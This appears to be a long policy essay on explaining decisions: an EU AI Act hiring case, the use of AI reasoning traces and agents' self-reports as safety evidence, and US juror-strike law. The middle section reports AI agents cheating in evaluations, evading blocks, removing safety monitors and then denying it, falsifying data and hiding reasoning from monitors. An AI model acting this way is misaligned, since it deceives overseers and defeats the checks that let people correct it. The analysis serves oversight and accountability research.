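Suppose that in January 2028 Ms Varga applies to a logistics company for a job as a purchasing manager. The company uses screening software from a vendor, which built it on a language model from a third firm. The software gives each of the 40 applicants a score out of 100 and a one-sentence reason. A recruiter reads each CV with the score and reason beside it, and invites six people to interview. The software gives Ms Varga 54, with the reason "limited experience of negotiating with suppliers", and the company rejects her.

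1. **The request.** The employer had to tell applicants that it was using the software, so Ms Varga knows to ask about it. The Act sets no deadline for the answer. Hospes and colleagues recommend borrowing the GDPR's one month.
2. **What the employer has.** The personnel department finds her CV, her score, the one-sentence reason, the recruiter's notes, some logs and the vendor's manual. None of these records how the model arrived at 54.
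3. **What the vendor has.** The vendor holds the technical documentation and the test results, and can run the model as often as it likes. But it owes Ms Varga nothing under Article 86, and the article gives the employer no right to make the vendor explain her score. The employer depends on the manual, the contract and the vendor's goodwill.
4. **The reply.** The employer writes that its software scored the applications, that a recruiter made the decision, and that the main reason was her limited experience with suppliers.

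The first half of this letter accurately describes the AI system's role. The second half is the model's self-explanation, copied by someone who had no way to tell whether it was right. If the employer resubmitted her CV with twice as much supplier experience, she would score about 55. If the CV instead showed a job during the two years she spent at home with a small child, she would score about 72, higher than four of the six people invited. The gap in her CV lowered her score, and the reason given in the letter had almost no effect on it.

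If the recruiter read the sentence about suppliers and believed it, limited experience really was one of his reasons for turning Ms Varga down, even though it hadn't lowered her score. The model's rationalization would then have contributed to his decision. An honest letter to her would have to give both the recruiter's reasons and what had lowered her score. The false reason also matters for human oversight, because a recruiter who had known about the gap might have ignored the score.

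An employer can't avoid the duty by pointing out that a person decided, according to Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the same Austrian ministry. Recital 171 refers to decisions based predominantly on the system's output, but they think Article 86 covers any use that could by its nature substantially influence the result, since otherwise the article would add nothing to the GDPR. They also think an employer can't avoid the duty by claiming that it used a high-risk system only for a minor preparatory task. If the recruiter had merely confirmed the ranking, Ms Varga could probably rely on the GDPR and its stricter standard, which calls for an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". Article 86 gives way wherever another EU law already provides the same right.

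The vendor has a stronger claim on its own supplier than the employer has on the vendor. The vendor and the firm behind the language model must agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply with the Act. Under the Omnibus, breaches of this duty can now bring a fine. A duty on the vendor to help the employer answer requests about particular decisions would help Ms Varga more. Until the law imposes this duty, employers can write it into their contracts. They could also insist on the right to rerun an application with changes, which would let them check the reason given without learning any trade secrets.

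An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs, which is a high-risk use, becomes the provider and must handle the documentation and testing itself. The chatbot's developer must then cooperate, unless it has clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. If the terms of use include that prohibition, the employer could have to meet all the provider's duties with little of the evidence it needs.

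### Who could check the letter

Probably no outsider will check the software before it goes on sale. Notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess products at that stage, currently deal with only one of the uses in Annex III, biometric systems such as face recognition. The vendor of a hiring tool assesses the tool itself. Even a notified body would examine the product and its documentation, not the letters that employers will write years later.

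Harmonised standards, which are technical specifications drawn up at the Commission's request, could still make the self-assessment a useful check. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. A standard could require the vendor to run the counterfactual test on several thousand sample applications and report how often the written reason named the fact that changed the score, or it could require only that the reasons be readable. This choice will probably matter more than any adjective in the Act, but the standards are late. The Commission must also publish guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, but it is not required to cover Article 86.

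After the sale, market surveillance authorities take over, the national bodies that can order dangerous products off the shelves. Under the Act, they can inspect an AI system's documentation and data and, under stricter conditions, its source code. Ms Varga can complain to one of these authorities, but Wendehorst and Dorffner doubt that such a complaint counts as a legal remedy.

The Omnibus gives some of this work to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. The office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions such as the systems of banks and police forces. It can order a company to give access to its system and "explanations relating to" it, appoint independent experts, and impose daily penalties until the company answers correctly and completely. If the firm behind the language model had sold the hiring tool itself,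 the AI Office would supervise that firm, while the national authority would still supervise the employer, so the party that explains a decision and the party that holds the evidence would have different supervisors.

The Act treats a false answer to an authority much more severely than a false letter to an applicant. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to an authority's request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover. Article 86 is not on the Act's list of breaches with a set maximum fine, so the penalty for a false letter generally depends on national law. If Ms Varga's employer sent her letter to the authority as its account of the decision, the sentence about suppliers could expose the employer to the larger fine. An employer that expects such a request has a good reason to test the sentence before sending it to anyone.

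Equality bodies may be her best hope, because penalising a gap for childcare could amount to indirect sex discrimination. Since the Omnibus, these bodies request the documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer where necessary. If the documentation is not enough to determine whether someone broke the law, the equality body can ask the authority to organise technical tests of the system. This is the only procedure in the Act that allows a suspicion of discrimination to lead to an experiment on the model, and it doesn't depend on what the letter said.

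The experiment has to be run while the logs still exist. The vendor must keep its technical documentation for ten years, but the employer may delete the logs after six months unless another law requires it to keep them longer. By the time Ms Varga has asked for an explanation, doubted it and found an equality body to take up her case, the employer may have deleted the record of the model's input and version.

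## Reasoning traces and agents' own reports as evidence of safety

Ms Varga's employer may delete its logs after six months, but the companies that build the most capable models keep much richer records, including the commands an AI agent ran and the reasoning it wrote between them. These companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now cite this reasoning as evidence that their systems are safe.

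Developers publish much of this evidence in system cards, technical reports that cover a system's development, testing, limits and safeguards, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The developer writes the card, picks most of the tests and owns the traces.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. To base one on reasoning traces, a developer would have to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning, and that a monitor can understand what it writes. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concluded that making such a case robust would require significant technical advances.

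### The system card for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses traces as evidence of good behaviour and also reports that traces have become less informative. OpenAI claims that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it more reliably does what its developers and users intend. Part of the support comes from a simulation of ordinary office work:

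1. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past use of AI agents.
2. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn and had both models write that turn. Another language model imitated the responses of the computer systems.
3. A monitor, also a language model, rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.
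4. OpenAI counted the flags at level 3 or above. Astra received 34 and Sol 73.

The difference is too large to be chance. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by "judging the model's chain of thought", and it reports in the same card that Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating there. Fewer flags could therefore mean less misbehaviour or less written evidence of it. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's cases and only 42% of Astra's, for example, both models would have misbehaved about 81 times.

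Such a steep fall in detection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI's examples of level 3 include actions that are visible without a reasoning trace, such as changing a script to get round a safeguard. Astra also did better than Sol in tests that look at actions. After an automatic reviewer had blocked a command, Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In a hacking exercise with a planted forbidden target, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

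Another difficulty is that Astra often suspects it is being tested. It voiced this suspicion in 9.6% of the simulated office tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model voiced this suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. This correction also depends on the traces, so it can't remove tasks in which a model suspected a test but didn't write it down. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra voiced such suspicions in 41.1% of its samples, and in 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

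OpenAI discloses all this and writes that its main protection against harm is the model's alignment, with monitoring as an extra layer. This is less reassuring because some of the evidence for alignment comes from the monitor.

*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects to drawing general conclusions about alignment from counts of flags on everyday tasks, and says OpenAI should claim only that Astra did better on these tests. *Astra is hard to monitor* praises most of OpenAI's statements about monitoring but argues that they play down how much of the ability to monitor has been lost.

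A safety case based on reasoning traces would also be harder to write for Astra. It can do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning. When OpenAI only told it about a monitor, it sometimes shortened its reasoning enough to avoid detection. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so misbehaviour that requires long planning should still leave readable reasoning in the trace.

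The decline extends beyond one company's tests. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the UK's AI Security Institute that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Why ungraded notes are better evidence

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that reasoning traces deserve some trust because of how companies train models. Its roughly 40 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute. Training rewards or penalizes a model's answers according to how they look to a grader, so the model learns not to admit in an answer that it cheated. The reasoning in a typical reasoning model is not graded directly, and training changes it only as far as it helps produce a better result.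 A plan to cheat can therefore remain in the trace, and models have written "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in theirs.

This explains why traces may be candid, but a candid trace can still leave things out. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why relevant reasoning might appear in a trace. The model may write it out from habit, which later training could remove, or because it needs to, which is the point METR made about hard tasks. Korbak and colleagues attribute this need to the architecture of current models. While a model produces a word, information passes through its layers in one direction only. The model can carry a late result back to the first layer only by writing it down and reading it again, so a long enough sequence of steps must go through the text. Even then, they warn, the text may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning.

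Both reasons weaken if somebody grades the notes. A developer grades them directly by rewarding traces that are short, tidy or inoffensive. Korbak and colleagues also describe indirect routes:

- The same network writes the notes and the answer, so training answers to please can change the notes as well.
- People who rate answers may see the notes too, and their opinion of the notes then affects the reward.
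- Developers read traces to find loopholes in training tasks and close them. Over several training runs, the cheating that survives may be the kind that leaves no trace.

Penalising a model for bad intentions in its reasoning can teach it to hide them, as Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025.

Once reasoning traces count as evidence of safety, their owner has a reason to want them to look harmless. Korbak and colleagues warn that if traces were published, a company that fears lawsuits and bad press would be under pressure to train its traces to "look safe", though they do not recommend for or against publication. An auditor who reads traces in private could create the same pressure if an alarming trace can delay a product.

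A company can give in to this pressure even without grading anything. Suppose it has two versions of a model, and each cheats on 10 tasks in 1,000. The first writes down its plan in 8 of the 10 cases, and the second in only 1. An auditor who counts suspicious traces will think the second version is eight times safer, so a company that wants approval will submit that one. The company has then selected the version that writes down its plans less often, even though it cheats just as much.

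The auditor can avoid this by starting from misbehaviour established another way and measuring how often the trace reveals it. The first version then scores 80% and the second 10%.

### How OpenAI measures what traces reveal

OpenAI has built a set of tests on this principle. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitorability means how well a monitor can predict something about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated, from the material the monitor sees. There are 13 evaluations of three types:

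- **Intervention.** These are counterfactual tests, such as the experiments with planted hints, with a monitor reading the trace.
- **Process.** They set a problem that has only a few routes to the right answer and check whether the monitor can identify the one the model took.
- **Outcome.** They use a fact about the result that they can establish separately, such as cheating on a programming task, and check whether the trace gives it away.

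The g-mean² score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flagged everything would clear no innocent cases and score zero. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) announced in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that OpenAI has since made most of the test data and the scoring code public.

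In the first results, from December 2025, monitors that read traces did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and answers, and models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. OpenAI also checked two of its large training runs and found that the main reward-based stage did not materially reduce monitorability. Nine months later, it reported that Astra, unlike earlier models, had become better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning during that same stage, so a good score for one model is weak evidence about its successor.

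One finding applies directly to explanations written for auditors. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and let them reason again before replying. Monitors learned more when they could read the new reasoning than when they saw only the reply. OpenAI infers from this that models are not forthcoming in their answers to users. Ms Novak's refusal letter is an answer of this kind.

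Korbak and colleagues had already objected that earlier tests, which mostly used simple questions, could not distinguish reasoning a model needs to write from reasoning it writes by habit. The intervention tests partly share this problem. A model may readily mention a hint but fail to mention sabotage, so the outcome tests are more relevant to safety.

But outcome tests need a reliable way to establish the outcome. For some programming tasks, OpenAI sets a length or speed limit so strict that only a cheating solution should pass. Outside researchers who rebuilt these tasks found that some could be solved honestly. One had a limit of 96 characters, and a model solved it in 93 without cheating. A monitor that correctly reported no cheating there would be marked wrong. The researchers also found that most of the questions with hints were unusable, and that the usable ones differ from model to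 model, so comparing two models' scores on these tests is risky.

OpenAI concedes that each test covers only one aspect of reasoning, that models may recognise the tests, and that better-behaved models leave fewer cases to detect. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an approach that takes less effort, in which another language model rates each trace for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the reasoning the answer requires). These ratings could identify traces that have turned into gibberish, but they seem much less useful for detecting rationalisations, which can be legible and include all the reasoning the answer should require.

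### Agents' reports compared with the record

An auditor can also ask the agent what it did. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tried this in tests of hacking ability and published the results in July 2026. The models had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system, under rules limiting what they could attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any step outside these limits as cheating, such as searching the internet for the solution.

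All five models AISI tested cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Each model did 475 runs, and the share with cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In total, about 260 of the 2,375 runs involved cheating. These are minimum figures, because AISI's automated monitor may have missed some cases.

When AISI asked the models about their conduct, the models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Constantin concludes that most would not admit to doing anything wrong. AISI is more careful because some models reported the action but called it permitted, possibly in good faith. An auditor should distinguish these replies from ones that don't acknowledge the action. "I looked the answer up online, which I thought was allowed" is useful evidence even if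 the lookup was not allowed, because it discloses that the model looked the answer up.

The reasoning traces did not fill this gap. Models often cheated without writing any reasoning about it. Claude Opus 4.7, which chooses how much to write before each action, rarely wrote anything before actions that counted as cheating. In other cases, a model reasoned about whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway. Even specialist evaluators sometimes lack this evidence. AISI couldn't analyse the traces of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at all because it did not have full access to them, and Apollo Research had the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol.

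In one of AISI's tests, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The alert did not depend on what the model wrote or later reported.

OpenAI published a clearer case of a false report in October 2026. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra was moving a program to a new setup and removed the connection to a safety monitor so that its code would match an example. It then told the user that it had not removed the monitor, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In a separate incident on 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It had been told not to send messages while searching a workplace chat, and it took this as a reason to stop the alerts.

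The denial was easy to disprove because the code showed whether the monitor was still there, but the motive is harder to establish. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and both read routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI suggests that this may be "benign" over-persistence but admits that it has no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company has also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

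An agent's false reports may be rare overall but common in the cases that matter. In a simulated research task, Apollo found that Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when Apollo questioned Astra afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. An auditor who relied on Astra's account could therefore miss some of the runs with falsified data.

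A record that the developer doesn't control is better still. In September 2026, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had filled an old German wiki for software developers with roughly 17,000 posts. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026).

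### What the rules for frontier developers ask

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to treating traces as evidence. Developers can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for developers to give independent evaluators access to their models' chains of thought, where these exist, and lists transparency into reasoning among emerging safety measures. It has no specific provision on whether the traces are faithful or whether the developer graded them in training. An evaluator with access could test faithfulness by experiment, but could hardly tell from reading the finished traces whether the developer had graded traces in training.

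California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. It has no rule about reasoning traces, though two of its provisions could apply to them indirectly:

- A developer must report an incident in which a model deceives it to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The false denial in October may well fall short of that threshold.
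- A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that cited clean traces as proof of safety, knowing that it had trained them to look clean, might break this rule.

Amendments made New York's RAISE Act similar to the Californian law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Neither law requires developers to report on the grading of traces.

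Reuters reported this month that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Neither commitment is specifically about traces. The standards could still help if they required developers to record how they used traces in training, because auditors could then check those records.

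Developers currently decide what to disclose about grading. OpenAI writes in the Astra card that it is "fairly confident" there was no significant direct grading of Astra's reasoning. That statement does not cover indirect ways grading could have affected the reasoning. Judging by the contents list in thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also discusses reasoning exposed to grading. The commentary's heading for that part adds "Quite a Lot".

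### Proposals for disclosure

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers run standard tests once these exist and report the results as appropriate. It also recommends that they prefer not to train traces to "look nice" and favour designs that need written reasoning for long problems. The main recommendations on training and design apply only "all else equal", and the Forum accepts that other considerations may override them. It does not recommend publishing the traces, because public scrutiny might push developers to sanitise them. This is consistent with the argument of Korbak and colleagues, though it also suits companies that would rather keep their traces private.

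Competition could push developers away from readable reasoning traces. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report for the think tank IAPS, point out that models that don't reason in human language might perform as well at lower cost. Even if every developer preferred readable traces, a developer that was the only one to keep them could lose customers. The report uses the term "monitorability tax" for what developers give up by keeping traces readable. The size of this tax determines whether voluntary agreements could work or whether countries would need laws or treaties. Delaney and colleagues want governments to start preparing ways to verify compliance now, and developers to publish test results in system cards.

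Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) is the most useful of the three for an auditor, because it doesn't leave the developer to mark its own work. It asks companies for three things:

1. **Verified facts about design.** Outsiders would confirm how much a model can compute without passing through readable text. They could do this by interviewing staff, with a channel for whistleblowers, and would not need to see the design itself.
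2. **Evidence with outside review.** Companies would regularly publish what they know about monitorability, perhaps every six months. Independent experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and report to the public.
3. **A published policy.** Each company would explain how it weighs performance against monitorability.

The first two would also cover internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. That would make it harder for a company to lose readable reasoning internally without outsiders noticing.

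The design report would not be enough on its own. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, so a report on architecture might have given no warning. Redwood's second request also covers training methods, so the information it asks for would be more likely to reveal such a change.

None of the three proposals specifically asks for a record of every reward, filter and selection decision that used the text of a trace. This seems a serious omission, because a developer could keep such a record automatically, and an auditor could compare it with the training code. The record would include the decision by the company in the earlier example, which chose the quieter version of its model without grading anything.

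The question also matters after something has gone wrong. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that capability must not advance at the expense of scrutiny. They begin with the 2026 incidents in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google interfered with other organisations' computer systems.

Courts often treat an accident differently from a deliberate act, but the record of what an agent did may not show which one occurred. In the October case, the code could prove that the agent had removed the monitor, and the agent's message could prove that it had denied doing so. Neither shows whether the agent misread an instruction or was trying to escape supervision, and OpenAI could not settle on an explanation. A court would have even more reason for caution, because the company that supplies the trace as evidence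 also trained the model that wrote it.

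## Reasons for striking jurors: how courts test explanations made to fit a rule

American courts have spent forty years deciding whether lawyers give their true reasons for removing jurors. Before a trial, each side may use a limited number of peremptory strikes, which remove prospective jurors without an explanation. Prosecutors long used these strikes to keep black people off juries.

In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), a prosecutor had struck all four black people on the panel, and the trial judge had remarked that the parties could strike anybody they wanted. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the strikes in a single trial can be enough to make a prosecutor explain them. Until then, many lower courts had demanded proof of the same conduct in case after case, which defendants could hardly ever supply. The procedure now has three steps, restated in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pitchford v. Cain*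 (2026):

1. The defence points to facts suggesting that the prosecutor struck a juror because of race.
2. The prosecutor gives a race-neutral reason.
3. The defence can argue that this was not the actual reason, and the judge decides whether it was.

The second step is very easy to pass, because the reason need not be persuasive or even plausible. In 1995 the Supreme Court accepted a juror's long hair and beard as a reason at this step. Only the third step tests whether the reason is faithful, and judges sometimes skip it. At Terry Pitchford's murder trial in Mississippi, the prosecutor struck four of the five black jurors, saying that one had come back to court 15 minutes late, two had brothers with convictions for violent offences, and the fourth, like Pitchford, was a young, unmarried father. The judge declared each reason race-neutral on hearing it, moved on, and later cut off the defence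 lawyer twice. In May 2026, when Pitchford had been imprisoned for more than 20 years, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the third step had never been carried out in his case.

### How lawyers came by acceptable reasons

In a separate opinion in *Batson*, Justice Thurgood Marshall warned that any prosecutor can easily come up with a neutral reason for striking a juror, and that trial judges are badly placed to second-guess it. His examples came from courts that already used a similar test. In one California case, the prosecutor's reasons included that a juror had a son about the defendant's age and that a juror "never cracked a smile". The majority replied that it had no reason to think prosecutors would fail in their duty.

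Some prosecutors soon had reasons ready before they met the jurors. At a 1995 training course, North Carolina's association of district attorneys handed out a sheet headed "Batson Justifications", which listed reasons such as a juror's dress, attitude and body language. A year later, an Illinois appeal court wondered sarcastically whether new prosecutors received a manual of time-tested race-neutral explanations.

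Dallas prosecutors used a subtler method, which was to get jurors to supply the reasons themselves. The U.S. Supreme Court described it in *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), which Gillman, Graber and Whittington reprint in shortened form. Before asking prospective jurors what they thought of the death penalty, the prosecutors described it, blandly to 94% of the white panelists but graphically to 53% of the black panelists. In the graphic version, the defendant would lie on a gurney and receive an injection until he was dead. Anyone who then expressed reluctance to impose the death penalty gave the prosecutors a neutral reason for a strike. The prosecutors also asked all of the black panelists, but only 27% of the others, a trick question about the minimum sentence for murder.

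A reason produced this way can pass a fact check because the juror did hesitate. But it is still a rationalization if the prosecutor wanted to strike the juror from the start and asked the question to get the hesitation.

### Comparing the jurors they struck with the jurors they kept

The panel for Thomas Miller-El's trial in 1986 had 108 people, 20 of them black. Nine of the 20 were excused for cause or by agreement, and the prosecution struck 10 of the other 11, or 91%. It struck 12% of the qualified panelists who were not black. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, but we can't tell from the percentages which of the stated reasons were false.

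For that, the Court looked at individual jurors. The prosecutor said he had struck Billy Jean Fields, a black man, because Fields would vote for death only if a murderer could not be rehabilitated. Fields had said he could impose the death penalty regardless. Sandra Hearn, who is white, had said she believed in the death penalty "if a criminal cannot be rehabilitated", and the prosecution accepted her without further questions. If Fields's views on rehabilitation had been the real reason for striking him, the prosecution should have objected to Hearn at least as much.

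This comparison is the counterfactual test with a second real person in place of an altered input. It is weaker than the original test because two people always differ in more than one way. Perhaps the prosecutor liked something else about Hearn that outweighed her doubts. The Court doesn't require an identical match, since no defendant could produce one, and instead relies on several comparisons that support the same conclusion.

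The same method refuted Texas's explanation for the graphic description. Texas argued that prosecutors had used it on people whose questionnaires showed mixed feelings about the death penalty, regardless of race. But all four black panelists with mixed feelings heard it, while only one of the three non-black panelists with mixed feelings did.

Many judges had seen much of this evidence and were not convinced. Justice Stephen Breyer counted 23 judges who had dealt with the case over 17 years. Of these, 16 found no violation and 6 found one.

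### What the prosecutors wrote down

Timothy Foster, a black teenager, went on trial for murder in Georgia in 1987. The prosecution struck all four black jurors who were still available, and an all-white jury sentenced him to death. The prosecutor gave eleven reasons for striking one of the four, Marilyn Garrett. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that they seemed reasonable enough on their face, then checked them against the record:

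| Reason for striking Garrett | What the record contained |
|---|---|
| She was divorced | The prosecution accepted three of the four divorced white jurors |
| At 34, she was too young | It accepted eight white jurors under 36, and one of 21 served |
| The defence hardly asked her about insanity, alcohol or publicity | The defence asked her several questions on each |
| She denied knowing the victim's neighbourhood, though her old school was close by | It accepted a white juror who gave almost the same answer and lived less than half a mile from the scene |

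A list of eleven reasons is harder to refute than a short one, because no juror the prosecutor kept will share all eleven, and the prosecutor can always say that the combination mattered. The Court examined each reason separately.

Foster had also used Georgia's open records law to obtain 103 pages of the prosecution's file. Someone had marked the names of black jurors in bright green on the jury lists. A handwritten page headed "definite NO's" listed six names, and the first five were those of the five qualified black jurors, one of whom the judge later excused. The prosecutor had told the trial court in writing that Garrett was "questionable" and that he decided to strike her on the last morning, when a strike unexpectedly became free. The page showed that this was false. Comparing jurors could have shown that her age and divorce were poor explanations, but not that the prosecution had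 decided in advance to strike her.

The explanations had also changed. Before the trial, the prosecutor said that the only thing that worried him about Eddie Hood, another black juror, was that Hood's son was about Foster's age and had a conviction for "basically the same thing", although the son's crime was stealing hubcaps. At a later hearing, the prosecutor said his main reason was that Hood belonged to the Church of Christ.

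The ABA Journal's *Juror strikes in capital murder case were based on race, SCOTUS rules* reports that Foster's lawyer, Stephen Bright, called the case "serendipitous" because the defence had managed to get the prosecution's notes. Defence lawyers rarely see such notes, and a prosecutor who has read about Foster's case is unlikely to keep any like them. Developers face a similar temptation to avoid leaving incriminating reasoning traces once auditors start reading them.

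### How often an objection succeeds

Objections under *Batson* have rarely succeeded on appeal. *Whitewashing the Jury Box* (Semel et al., 2020) reported that the California Supreme Court had reviewed 142 such cases in 30 years and found a violation in three. *Thirty Years of Disappointment* (Pollitt and Warren, 2016) identified 114 appeal decisions on the merits in North Carolina, and in none of them had the court rejected a prosecutor's reason for striking a minority juror.

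We can't tell from these figures how many of the reasons were false. Appeal courts see a selected set of cases and defer to the trial judge, who watched the lawyer give the explanation. Some of the strikes were surely honest, but it would be surprising if all 114 were, given what turned up in the two files that anyone examined closely.

### Rules that stop asking for the motive

Washington State adopted General Rule 37 in 2018, after its Supreme Court had said in an earlier case that the *Batson* procedure had to change. Under the rule, judges must refuse a strike if "an objective observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor" in it, even if nobody proves that the lawyer meant to discriminate. The observer is assumed to know that unconscious and institutional bias, as well as deliberate bias, have kept people off juries.

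Washington Courts' *GR 37* now presumes some reasons for striking a juror invalid because of their history in the state, including prior contact with the police, distrust of the police, living in a high-crime neighbourhood and receiving state benefits. The judge must still consider whether other jurors gave similar answers and were not struck. The rule also bars vague, unverified claims about a juror's demeanour, as the Washington Supreme Court's *State v. Hogan* explains. That excludes the favourite reasons on North Carolina's sheet.

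California's law, AB 3070, has applied to criminal trials since 2022. It sets a slightly higher bar (a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable person would see race or another protected trait as a factor) and has a longer list of suspect reasons. A lawyer can justify a strike with a listed reason only by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that the reason is unrelated to the juror's group and bears on the juror's fairness.

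The clearest results so far are in the appeal courts. In 2013 the Washington Supreme Court noted that the state's appeal courts had never overturned a conviction because a trial judge wrongly rejected a *Batson* objection. Under the new rule, the court ordered a new trial in *State v. Tesfasilasye* (2022) over the strikes of two jurors. In another case, a trial judge allowed a strike based partly on the judge's own impression of the juror's demeanour, and the Court of Appeals reversed the convictions. The state's Supreme Court then held that appeal courts must decide such questions without deferring to the trial judge (Hall Approved's *Washington Supreme Court, 2025*). This follows from the test, because a trial judge is no better placed to know what an imaginary observer would think. The increase in reversals shows that courts now enforce the rule, but it doesn't prove that juries have become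 fairer.

Someone who distrusts the police may really be less willing to believe a police witness, which gives prosecutors a serious objection to these rules. Under them, a judge can reject a strike even when the lawyer's reason is honest and relevant. The rules accept this drawback deliberately, and it seems tolerable because a judge can still remove anyone who admits to being unable to judge the case fairly.

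Abolishing peremptory strikes is the only one of these remedies that makes the explanation unnecessary. Marshall favored it, and Breyer came close to agreeing with him in *Miller-El*. England has done without the strikes for decades, and Arizona ended them in 2022. The group that worked on Washington's rule considered abolition but decided that the strikes were still useful.

### Holding an agency to its reasons

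Courts similarly judge a government agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it acted. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had ruled against managers who bought shares in their own company during its reorganisation, basing its order on principles it believed courts had already established. The Supreme Court found that those principles did not support the order, and refused to consider the better arguments that the commission's lawyers offered afterwards.

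In *Miller-El*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a judge must assess the reason the prosecutor gave for striking a juror, and that a court cannot save a failed reason by thinking of a better one. This rule matters because a clever lawyer can nearly always think of a better reason.

The *Chenery* rule doesn't stop an agency from issuing the same order again with new reasoning. The commission did this, and the Court upheld the new order in 1947. The rule also doesn't test whether the agency's first reasons were true, and courts seldom check. The Supreme Court did in 2019, after the Commerce Department said it wanted a citizenship question in the census to help enforce voting rights. The record showed that the secretary had first decided on the question and then looked for a department to request it, and the Court rejected the stated reason as contrived.

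### People who believe their own reasons

The prosecutors in Foster's case misled the court, but a lawyer can also give a false reason while believing it. Marshall quoted an earlier judge's remark that a lawyer "may lie to himself", and added that a prosecutor might sincerely find a black juror sullen but not think the same of a white juror who behaved identically.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the classic evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. No one gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behavior by working out a plausible cause, which is why outsiders guess much the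 same reasons. Mayne and colleagues similarly found that a different model's explanation worked almost as well as a model's own.

In the choice-blindness experiments, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then used a card trick to hand them the other one. The participants missed most of the swaps and explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. One man praised earrings that the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing. People can still know their reasons in some cases, as a shopper who picks the cheaper stockings probably does.

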